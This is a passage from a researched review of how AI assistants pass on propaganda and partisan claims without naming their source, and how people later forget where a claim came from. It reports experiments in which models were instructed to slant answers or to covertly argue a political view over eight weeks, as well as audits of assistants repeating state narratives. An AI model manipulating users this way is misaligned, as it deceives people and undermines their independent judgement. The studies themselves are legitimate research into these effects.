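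The choice of topic has the same effect. GDI deliberately chose subjects that it had already shown to lack reliable coverage, so its 70% rate describes a bad case. Greene and Shapiro found the least agreement with the Kremlin on ordinary questions about Ukraine, a subject that thousands of journalists cover. Both results can be right, and averaging them would be a mistake. GDI's rate is from October 2026, so newer models haven't solved the problem where reliable coverage is missing.

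A large number of answers can make a study seem more precise than it is. ISD's 300 answers come from 15 questions, which the researchers translated and put to each assistant, and Alyukov and colleagues' 416 answers come from 13. Repeating a question shows how consistent an assistant is, but it is little guide to how the assistant would handle a different question. Greene and Shapiro's nearly 90,000 answers come from 6,000 questions, so theirs is the best estimate for questions of the kind they asked, though it doesn't measure how often assistants launder claims. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) also reports that when models present the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. In the remaining cases the reader gets that view without a correction, and whether the answer launders it depends on whether it names the Kremlin.

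Web search also has an effect, though its size is uncertain. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers in NewsGuard's chatbot tests doubled in the year to August 2025. Over that year assistants gained access to the web, but they also began to answer more of the questions they used to decline, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

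The language of the question matters more in some audits than in others. Lin and Blachez tested 11 assistants on ten pro-China falsehoods and found that the assistants repeated them 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The two results are compatible because the Chinese state dominates what people can read in Mandarin, while Russia has no similar control over what they can read in German or Italian. However, Euronews (2026) reported that Policy Genome, a research project that studied questions about the war in Ukraine, found that the language of the question affects how likely the answer is to contain propaganda.

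However, the effect is hard to predict from who adapted a model. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models with a common base, including one adapted for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users, by asking them about ten wartime narratives in three languages. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

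Most of these audits, even those that found high rates, probably underestimate how often assistants repeat biased claims in general, because they test false claims or count links to known outlets. Neither method would catch the claim about 4,000 restaurant jobs, because the number is correct and the *Shift Ledger* is not on any list of known outlets. Lin and Blachez partly addressed this by also counting stock phrases of the Chinese government, such as the one that calls Taiwan "an inalienable part of China". They found these phrases in 7% of English answers and 18% of Mandarin ones. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) found that models that look neutral on factual tests can still favor one side in how they frame the war in Ukraine.

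### Compared with ordinary search

Search engines are the fairest comparison, since people who don't ask an assistant will often use a search engine instead. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put the same 30 questions to six assistants and four search engines. They counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines left the false claim unchallenged more often than the assistants did.

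The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries rebutted the false claims most of the time, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair but applies to almost every audit in the table.

NPR also found that, in most cases, AI answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results did. FDD gives examples that suggest otherwise. For one question on each of the three conflicts FDD studied, ChatGPT cited Al Mayadeen, a Hezbollah-affiliated outlet that did not appear in Google's first 100 results for the same question. But FDD picked these examples because they were striking, so NPR's count is the better guide.

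Search engines and assistants that link to an outlet at similar rates may still launder its claims at different rates. A search result shows the outlet's name and headline, and the reader has to choose to open it, whereas an assistant may restate the outlet's claim in its own words. Web traffic figures suggest that few people then follow the link. According to Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, ChatGPT and Claude each sent fewer than 5,000 visits to Sputnik's international site in one quarter, though together they accounted for about 6% of the visits that reached it from other sites. These figures don't count people who read the answer without following the link.

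### Partisan outlets at home

Audits of domestic sources usually test whether an assistant leans left or right. In Forum AI's study, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right. These findings are about the answers, though, and an assistant could produce a slanted answer from balanced sources.

In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, Jaidka and Furniturewala compared the articles that GPT-4o returned for about 80 American queries through ChatGPT's website with those it returned through two other search services.

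| Leaning of the articles' outlets | ChatGPT website | NewsAPI | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 55% | 72% | 35% |
| Right | 6% | 22% | 57% |
| No label | 39% | 6% | 8% |

The same model switched from citing mostly left-leaning outlets to citing mostly right-leaning ones when the researchers changed the search service. The sample is small and the model is old, but the result is a reason to be wary of any claim that a particular assistant "cites the left". Ordinary search isn't a neutral baseline either, since Google News leaned further left than GPT-4o with NewsAPI on most topics in the study's main comparison.

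Sources differ from product to product, so an audit of one assistant's sources is a poor guide to another's. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, summarises a 2025 study by Yang of more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. Each company's systems cited different sources, although the citations were concentrated in similar ways. Another study that Tannenbaum cites, by Grossman and colleagues, found little overlap in sources even among three Google products, Search, AI Overviews and Gemini.

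A left or right label is also a crude measure of what matters for laundering, because it puts a newspaper with mostly liberal readers in the same group as a campaign's own website and may not cover a trade association at all. Lists of outlets also miss relevant documents, as they do in training text. In search results about Russian narratives, *SWARM* (2026) found that a list of blocked domains missed 251 documents that human readers had judged supportive of those narratives. Of these, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news organisations, governments, international bodies or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia. A columnist can reach that view independently, so judging documents by content may count honest agreement as propaganda.

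For interest groups, the nearest evidence comes from marketing. Tannenbaum, who works for Aiso, a company that tracks how often brands appear in AI answers, analysed almost 35,000 answers to questions that didn't name the brand. When neither the brand nor its website appeared in the assistant's search, GPT mentioned the brand 2.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8%. When the assistant cited the brand's own website, without having searched for the brand by name, GPT mentioned it 49% of the time and Gemini 58%. This is only a correlation, and selling a product isn't the same as arguing about a wage law, but it suggests that a lobby may be able to influence answers more easily through search than through training. A single article in the *Shift Ledger* might be enough to influence Ruth's answer if the assistant fetches it when she asks her question.

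## How people receive a partisan claim from an assistant

If Ruth had read about the 4,000 jobs in the *Shift Ledger* and known that restaurant owners pay for it, she would probably have given the number less weight. People constantly make this kind of adjustment in politics, but unevenly. They tend to trust outlets on their own side and discount those on the other, and they often see balanced coverage as slanted against them, a tendency researchers call the hostile media effect. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, suggest that partisan wording can also put readers on the defensive before they have considered the argument.

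An assistant that restates a claim in its own voice removes the source's name and may also remove the original wording. This should make the claim more persuasive to readers who would have distrusted the source, but it may make it less so to readers who would have trusted it, because they no longer see an endorsement they value. A lobby therefore has the most to gain from laundering when it wants to reach people who are undecided or opposed.

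There is good evidence that AI summaries soften partisan wording. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had the AI features of three web browsers summarise 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. The summaries were more neutral than the originals for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and less angry for 56% of the articles that expressed anger. The browsers reduced anger much more often than slant, so a reader can get a calm summary that still favours one side. Browser users at least have the original article open, while people who ask a chatbot usually don't.

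### Whose judgement people accept

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines. Another also saw ChatGPT's verdict on each, ranging from accurate to inaccurate. A third saw ratings of political leaning from the news service GroundNews, and a fourth saw those ratings reversed.

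The GroundNews ratings made headlines more believable to participants when the leaning matched their own, but participants discounted the headlines when it didn't. The ratings had the least effect on conservatives. ChatGPT's verdicts worked about equally well across the political groups. People rated headlines highest when ChatGPT had labeled them accurate and lowest when it had labeled them inaccurate.

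The paper's title overstates its results. On average, GroundNews raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT did, and ChatGPT did better mainly on people's willingness to share. ChatGPT also judged the headline, while GroundNews described its politics, which is likely to provoke a partisan reaction. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from what the ratings covered rather than from who gave them. A fairer test would have ChatGPT and a human institution give the same verdict on the same headline.

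Liberals and conservatives in this experiment both rated centrist headlines as more accurate than those from their own side, which complicates the usual account of partisan trust. If people are more inclined to believe claims that seem neutral, an assistant's even tone may by itself make a partisan claim more believable.

Many users regard assistants as neutral. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the British general election of July 2024. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 62% considered them politically neutral and 87% accurate. People who suspect chatbots of bias may avoid using them for this purpose, so these figures may not reflect the views of voters in general. The survey also predates some of the political fighting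 over AI, including the order President Trump issued against "woke AI" in July 2025.

It is less clear whether people accept an AI fact-check that goes against their own side. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes an experiment in two countries in which AI fact-checks worked mostly on progressives. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes one in which fact-checks made Republicans engage less with misleading posts, especially when an AI did the checking. The first experiment measured what people said they believed and would share, while the second measured how they reacted to fictional posts, which may explain some of the difference in results. According to the University of Florida, another study found that AI fact-checks can reduce partisan bias in how people read a message even when the fact-checks don't directly change anyone's mind.

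### When people think the assistant takes sides

An assistant's reputation for neutrality is easy to damage. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold, and each participant had a short conversation with it. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the other party. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

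Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The milder warning was almost as effective, so the photograph seems to have added little. In the transcripts, people who read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more than the others, which suggests that they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

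More than two-thirds of the persuasion survived even the strong warning. What the warning did block was sound information, since ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus. A warning about an assistant as a whole makes people more sceptical of everything in its answers, including the parts they ought to believe. Ruth needs to be sceptical of one number, and a general warning wouldn't tell her which. (A notice that a text is AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, according to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), though *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an intent to persuade does.)

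An earlier experiment suggests that being suspicious of a model doesn't protect people from its influence. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to liberal, conservative or neutral versions of GPT-3.5, without telling them that the model might be biased. The conversations covered obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, and a task in which participants divided a city's spare funds between four services. People moved towards the model's side, often against their own party's. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5.

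Of the people who used a slanted model, 54% recognised that it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice the bias. Some participants probably received more blatantly slanted answers than others, which would have made the bias easier to notice but also put more pressure on their views. This could hide a benefit of noticing. Only about 100 people noticed the bias, so the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge.

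DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned their warning at random and had seven times as many participants, so their study is better evidence that suspicion weakens persuasion. But their participants learned before the conversation that the assistant was against their own party. Someone who senses a slant halfway through a conversation about an unfamiliar subject has less reason to resist. Ruth, who has no strong view on wages, is more like the people in the earlier experiment.

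### Accurate summaries that shift opinion

The slanted models in that experiment used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but differed in emphasis. The conservative model's responses focused on safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model's on fairness. An assistant can emphasise one side's concerns without stating anything false, even when nobody has told it to take a side.

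In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read summaries of two little-known events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

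| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no instruction to take a side | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

All the summaries were factually accurate, but the default version still moved opinion by a tenth of a point, about half as much as the deliberately liberal one. Readers who ask the same factual question in two places can therefore end up with slightly different political opinions. The difference doesn't show which text is neutral, because Wikipedia has its own emphases.

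The assistant's liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, but its conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that familiar events such as the attacks of 11 September would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. A new wage law in one state is more like the Seattle strike, in that people are less likely to have firm opinions about it.

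Two other studies suggest that ordinary answers have little political effect. In Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's own position, but the whole average effect came from conversations with models instructed to argue for one side. Luettgau and colleagues ran trials in which people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. The two groups changed almost identically, both in their belief in true and false statements and in their agreement with progressive and conservative views. But the chatbots couldn't search the web, so the trials provide little evidence about claims that an assistant takes from a page like the *Shift Ledger*'s.

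### How large the effects are and how long they last

The largest effects come from long conversations in which the assistant is trying to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive on questions of British policy than skilled human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its advantage over the best debaters disappeared.

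Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims participants received had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. If people can't pick out false claims in a conversation, they are unlikely to do better with a true number that misleads by omission, such as one that leaves out the winter.

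Most of the persuasion faded. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. But these figures measure attitudes, and people can remember a claim after their attitude has faded. Ruth could again have no strong view about the wage law and still tell people that it eliminated 4,000 jobs.

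Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

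Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in votes on a hypothetical ballot proposal, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The covert effect is small enough that it could be zero. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed shifts of 0.034 standard deviations for the covert version and 0.36 for the open conversation.

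The result was weak mainly because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to prompt mentions of it, 40% of the people with the covert version never saw one. If the other 60% account for the entire effect, it averaged about 0.06 standard deviations among them, still far below the effect of the open conversation. Karell has suggested that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but Velez and colleagues' surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear growth in the effect.

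This is reassuring about a company that wants to slip its opinions into conversations about holiday plans, but less so about Ruth, who brought up the wage law herself. A side test in the same project is closer to her case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable picture of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. One claim in an otherwise balanced answer would presumably have a smaller effect, since that assistant was instructed to slant the whole conversation.

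### The case for losing the byline

Crooked Timber's objection to discounting what lobbyists say also applies to partisan news. A conservative who ignores an accurate report because a liberal channel broadcast it ends up worse informed. The same person might judge the report more fairly if an assistant passed it on without the channel's name or tone.

Feroz and Kunst provide the best support for this. They took ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, choosing ones that conservatives particularly distrusted, and had an OpenAI model rewrite them. In their first experiment the model only replaced emotional words with milder ones. The headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" kept its argument, but "attack" became "criticism". The rewording made no difference to the 176 conservatives who took part.

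In a second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a style meant to suit conservatives. Conservatives' trust in the headlines rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and they found the headlines more complete. Liberals also trusted the new versions slightly more. The gain among conservatives was modest, but the headlines were among the channel's least trusted.

The model's method is less encouraging, because it can hide who made a claim. In the reworded headline, the policy is "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the reader doesn't learn by whom. One of the examples the researchers gave the model turned a columnist's accusation into "concerns grow". The word "critics" in Ruth's answer has the same effect. Some of the added trust may also reflect changes in substance, because a separate group of conservatives said in 38% of their judgements that the rewording had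 altered a factual claim.

How much a fairer hearing helps readers also depends on the evidence they get. If the assistant tells Ruth about the usual winter losses along with the 4,000 jobs, she can judge the claim on its merits, and the owners' name hardly matters. Losing the byline helps readers when the assistant does the checking that a suspicious reader would have done, but harms them when it passes on the source's selection of facts unchecked.

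### The comparison that is missing

Few of these studies present the same partisan claim as coming from both an outlet and an assistant. Hoq and colleagues varied the rating beside a headline, while Feroz and Kunst varied its wording. Shu and colleagues compared different texts about the same events. In the persuasion experiments, the assistant made its own argument instead of relaying someone else's.

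Two studies come closer to testing how people receive a partisan claim from an assistant. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* describes experiments that gave 1,197 Americans an article on gun regulation and varied its supposed author. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, varied the politics of the sources that an AI cited when it corrected partisan falsehoods. But the first study changed an article's author, which isn't the same as removing an interest group's name from a claim, and the second tested corrections, which oppose a partisan claim instead of passing it on.

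A direct test would show people the 4,000-jobs claim, in the same words, in one of three places: a *Shift Ledger* article with a note on who funds the publication, an assistant's answer that names the restaurant owners, or an assistant's answer that says only "critics". The difference in belief between the two answers would measure the effect of leaving out the name. The difference between the article and the answer that names the owners would measure the effect of getting the claim from an assistant. The researchers would need to report results separately for people who like and dislike the source, because a rise in belief in one group could cancel a fall in the other.

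## How people remember and lose the source of a claim

An experiment like that would measure what people believe a few minutes after reading, but Ruth repeats the figure a month later, when much depends on what she still remembers. Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots existed, mostly with word lists, recorded voices and photographs of strangers.

### Memories without labels

The standard account is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. It holds that people usually infer where a memory came from, because the memory has no label recording its source. They rely on the details they still remember, such as the wording, the look of a page, where they were sitting and what they thought at the time, and on what they know about how different sources look and sound. If Ruth remembers a newspaper's typeface around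 the number, she will conclude that she read it in a newspaper, but if she remembers only the number, she may take it for something she has always known.

Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, that correct and mistaken judgements come from this same process. Most are quick and rough. People search their memories more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences, which is rarely the case for a remark over lunch.

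Ruth can remember a number after forgetting its source because recognising a claim and naming its source depend on different things. To recognise the claim, she only needs it to feel familiar. To name its source, she needs a link between the claim and the place where she read it, and she has to form that link while reading. She could remember the figure of 4,000 jobs and know of the *Shift Ledger* without connecting the two. Researchers therefore test the two kinds of memory separately. *The list strength effect in source memory* (Osth et al., 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which participants judge whether a word was on a list and, in a separate test, recall a detail such as the colour it was printed in.

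Anything that weakens the link between a claim and its source makes errors more likely. Johnson and Mitchell mention time pressure, a focus on one's own emotions, and divided attention while first meeting the information or trying to recall its source. Similar sources are also easy to confuse. After Energizer began advertising with a drumming pink bunny, up to 40% of the people who praised the ads reportedly credited its competitor Duracell. *Aging and source monitoring* (Henkel, Johnson and DeLeonardis, 1998) reports that similarity causes more confusion as people age.

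An assistant may make its sources harder to tell apart because it removes details that help readers remember where a claim came from. A reader who forgets the names of a trade association's site and a national newspaper may still remember a garish banner or a familiar masthead. In an assistant's answer, claims from both appear in the same typeface and tone.

### Sure of the claim, sure of the wrong source

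People who remember a claim well tend to be confident about where it came from, even when they are wrong. Sanders, Cowell and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, building on experiments by Starns and Ksander. In the earlier experiments, participants studied words next to a picture of a man's or woman's face. Some words appeared twice more with a picture of an animal. The repetition was meant to strengthen memory for the word without helping participants remember the face.

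It made memory for the face worse. The share of wrong answers about faces that people gave with high confidence rose from 25% to 37% in one experiment and from 26% to 39% in another. Sanders and colleagues then replaced the animal pictures with a simple recall exercise, which interfered less with memory for the original picture. This time, confidence in the source rose for both right and wrong answers.

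A claim that has been copied many times is like the words with the extra pictures. If Ruth reads the 4,000 jobs figure in an assistant's answer, then in a headline and again in a friend's post, she will remember the number better. She may also become more confident about where she first saw it, without any better reason for that confidence.

In extreme cases, people supply a source for something that never happened. Frenda and colleagues (2012) asked 5,269 people about three real political events and an invented one, each with a photograph. About half remembered the invented event, and 27% remembered seeing it on the news.

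### Working backwards from the claim

When people can't remember the details of a source, they guess from what they expect. They expect a complaint about the cost of a minimum wage to come from business and one about low pay to come from a union. Ruth may therefore work out the right kind of source for the 4,000 jobs figure without remembering anything about it. Guessing "some restaurant lobby, probably" would be enough to make her careful with the number.

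Guessing of this kind can pass for memory in a test. Suppose people have read claims from a business site and a union site, and remember the true source of 30% of them, whichever site it was. For the rest, they choose the site that fits the claim 80% of the time. Their scores will be:

Claims from the expected site: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86%

Claims from the unexpected site: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44%

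They look almost twice as good at remembering expected sources, although their memory is the same for both. (These numbers are invented, but researchers use models of this general kind to separate memory from guessing.)

Once researchers make that correction, memory for unexpected sources is at least as good as memory for expected ones. Schaper and Bayen (2025) review this work in *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*. They give the example of an American Republican, whom people would expect to favour low corporate taxes but not to oppose the right to bear arms. A strong clash with expectations probably attracts attention, which helps people remember who spoke, while a mild clash makes no difference.

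People predict that they will remember expected sources better than unexpected ones, but the opposite is true. In Schaper and Bayen's experiments, participants studied objects in expected or unexpected rooms, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom or shampoo in a kitchen, and thought they would remember the expected pairings better. Explaining the research to them in detail beforehand reduced this mistake but didn't remove it. Ruth may likewise feel sure she'll remember that a complaint about wages came from a restaurant lobby, because she would expect such a lobby to make it.

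People rely more on expectations as their memory weakens. *Stereotypes as Source-Monitoring Cues* reports that people wrongly attributed behaviour to a person more often when it fit a stereotype of that person than when it broke the stereotype, but only when the source was hard to identify and their recollection was impaired. Time may have a similar effect. In a 2008 experiment by Kleider and colleagues, people remembered expected and unexpected actions about equally well at first, but after two days they remembered the expected ones better.

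*People Remember Liked Political Policies as Having Been Attributed to Their Own Party* (Bailey, 2022) describes, in its literature review, an experiment by Coronel and colleagues. People misremembered fictional politicians as supporting policies typical of the politicians' parties, and their brain responses during these errors looked much like those during accurate memories. That suggests some of the errors weren't conscious guesses. People who make such errors may not feel any uncertainty that would prompt them to check.

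Guessing a claim's source from its content works best for predictable claims, so it fails where the source would be most informative. If a restaurant owners' association admitted that the wage law had eliminated no jobs, that would be good evidence because the admission goes against its interest. A reader who forgot the source would probably attribute the claim to a union and give it less weight than it deserves. Ruth might instead give the figure of 4,000 jobs too much weight. Because it is an official statistic, she could reasonably guess that it came from a government agency. She would be right about the number's origin but would not know that the lobby chose the six months.

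### When a summary removes the clues

A claim's wording helps a reader guess its source. "This law is strangling family restaurants" sounds like a restaurant owner, while "employment in restaurants fell by 4,000" could come from almost anyone. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues tested often softened anger and sometimes softened slant, so they probably removed some of these clues. Ruth's answer keeps one, the word "critics".

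Stating an opinion as a fact may also make people worse at remembering who said it. Mirny and Spiller (2025) ran 13 experiments for *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*. In the first, participants saw eight people, each with a name, a photograph, two factual statements and two opinions. They later had to pick the right person for each claim from 16 faces. They chose correctly for 46.8% of the opinions and 34.3% of the facts. The gap was mostly three to five percentage points in later experiments, which used material such as book reviews, reviews of flats and medical advice. Participants were no better overall at recognising the opinions, so the advantage was specific to remembering who had said them.

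Mirny and Spiller propose that an opinion tells the listener something about the speaker, which strengthens the link between the opinion and the speaker. Facts about the speaker, such as "I play tennis every Monday", had the same advantage as opinions. In another experiment, some participants learned that the people in the photographs were only passing on other people's book reviews. Correct answers then fell from 36.8% to 27.5% for opinions and from 33.5% to 26.5% for facts.

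An assistant also passes on what others have written, so people may find it harder to remember which assistant gave them a claim than which columnist made it. But the finding about opinions is harder to apply to the *Shift Ledger*. When Mirny and Spiller used media outlets instead of individuals as the sources in a supplementary experiment, the difference between opinions and facts disappeared (26.8% for opinions, 27.7% for facts). The stronger reason to think that neutral summaries make partisan sources harder to recover is therefore that they remove clues people could use to guess the source.

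### Remembering that a source was dishonest

A reader can discount a claim without remembering who made it, as long as she remembers that the source was unreliable. Rahhal, May and Hasher (2002) tested this kind of memory in *Truth and Character*. They played 48 younger and 48 older adults recordings of two speakers, John and Mary, reading trivia statements, such as how long it takes to boil an ostrich egg. Participants knew beforehand that everything one speaker said was true and everything the other said was false. After ten minutes on a maze puzzle, half of each age group had to say who had read each statement, and the other half had to say whether it was true.

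| Correct answers for statements people recognised | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | 92% | 85% |
| Whether it was true | 88% | 90% |

The older adults were worse at remembering which voice they had heard, but not at remembering whether the claim was true. Each voice always went with the same verdict, so both groups had heard the same information. Rahhal and colleagues suggest that older people pay more attention to the value of what they hear than to its sound. If so, an older reader could forget an outlet's name and still remember that it was untrustworthy.

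The younger adults didn't remember honesty better than identity, so the result doesn't show that people in general do. A second experiment described strangers in photographs as good or evil and produced a similar pattern, but less clearly. Younger adults scored 78% on remembering the voice and older adults 67%, while on character the scores were 75% and 73%. The difference between those two gaps narrowly missed statistical significance. *Specific and partial source memory*, a later study of ageing, cites Rahhal and colleagues, among many others, as confirming the less surprising half of their result, that older people have trouble remembering who said something.

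The conditions were also much easier than Ruth's. Participants had a simple rule about who was lying, knew a test was coming and took it minutes later. No one gives Ruth such a rule, and the *Shift Ledger* is not entirely false. She would need to remember that its numbers are accurate but its selection of them is untrustworthy, which is harder to remember than "Mary lies".

### Remembering whose side it was on

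Bailey tested memory for political attribution more directly, in two studies for a master's thesis. Students rated policies that neither American party was known for, such as a tax break for families who adopt. Bailey then attributed each policy at random to the Democrats or the Republicans. Later, students rated which party each policy had been attributed to, on a scale from 1 (completely confident it was the Republicans) to 7 (completely confident it was the Democrats). Because the policies were fairly neutral, their content gave students little help in guessing the party.

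When students took the test within minutes, the average answer was 5.89 for policies attributed to Democrats and 2.28 for those attributed to Republicans. In the other study, with a delay of one to two days, the averages were 4.65 and 3.36, still on the correct side of the midpoint but only about a third as far from it. The studies used different students and partly different policies, and the scale mixes accuracy with confidence, so the comparison doesn't give a rate of forgetting. It does suggest that people quickly forget the political label on an otherwise neutral claim.

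Students also tended to misremember policies they had liked from the start as coming from their own party, and policies they had disliked as coming from the other. The effect was small, and in the study with the longer delay it appeared only for policies attributed to Democrats. If it is real, readers who like a claim may later credit it to a source they favor more than the actual one.

### Familiar claims feel true

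Repetition makes a claim seem truer, a result known as the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 study by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, students rated plausible statements in three sessions two weeks apart and gave higher ratings to the ones that appeared in every session. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992), in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, tested how far knowing that a source is unreliable counteracts the effect of familiarity on belief. They paired statements with sources that participants knew to be truthful or untruthful, and later asked how true the statements were. A statement from the truthful source can seem true because the listener remembers the source or because the statement is familiar. Only familiarity can make a statement from the untruthful source seem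 true, since anyone who remembers the source will reject it.

Let R be the chance that someone remembers the source, and F the chance that they accept a familiar statement when they don't. Then:

P(accept, truthful source) = R + (1 − R) × F

P(accept, untruthful source) = (1 − R) × F

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R, and F follows from that. As an invented example, suppose people accept 40% of statements they have never heard before, and F is 60%. If they remember the source half the time, they accept 80% of the truthful source's statements and 30% of the untruthful one's. The warning works here, because people accept the untruthful source's statements less often than new ones. If they remember the source only a fifth of the time, the figures become 68% and 48%. People now accept the untruthful source's statements more often than new ones, although F hasn't changed and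 nobody has offered new evidence for those statements.

In the actual experiments, people rated statements from the untruthful source as truer than new ones unless the sources were especially memorable. When Begg and colleagues made it harder for participants to use what they remembered, the influence of recollection fell but that of familiarity stayed the same. A source's bad name therefore protects a reader only for as long as she can recall it and connect it to the claim. (Attitudes, as opposed to judgements of truth, may change differently over time.)

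For someone who never saw the source, R is zero from the beginning. If the assistant's word "critics" is the only attribution Ruth has seen, each further encounter with the 4,000 jobs figure can make it more familiar, and she has no memory of the *Shift Ledger* to weigh against that familiarity.

### News from search and social media

Before chatbots arrived, search engines and social networks were already bringing people stories from outlets they hadn't chosen. The best evidence on whether readers noticed the outlet comes from a British study, reported mainly in Kalogeropoulos and Newman (2017), *‘I Saw the News on Facebook’*, which the Reuters Institute published with support from Google. The polling company YouGov recorded the browsing of people who had agreed to it, then surveyed them about a story 10 to 48 hours after they had opened it. The survey gave the headline and a list of sites,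 and asked which one had published the story. In all, 1,609 adults answered 3,128 surveys.

| How people reached the story | Named the outlet | Named the outlet, if it was their main news source | Remembered the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the outlet's own site | 81% | 92% | 76% |
| Social media | 47% | 80% | 67% |
| Search engine | 37% | 72% | 57% |

Using the same data, Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen (2019), in *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*, found that the advantage of going directly to an outlet remained after they controlled for people's demographics and media habits. How much of the article people read and how interested they were in news also mattered, according to Nielsen (2018), in *Do people know where they get their news from?*

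Among loyal readers, gaps of 12 and 20 points remain between routes, so Kalogeropoulos and Newman's own figures don't quite support their claim that the differences almost disappear. Guessing also complicates the result, because someone who reads the BBC every day and answers "BBC" whenever in doubt will do well on BBC stories without remembering anything. The figures for people reading an outlet that wasn't their main source are a better guide to memory. The report doesn't give them, but its percentages and sample sizes imply roughly 63% for direct visits, 38% for social media and 32% for search.

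The study can't show whether people who couldn't name the outlet up to two days later had forgotten it or never noticed it. Most of them said they couldn't remember rather than naming the wrong outlet.

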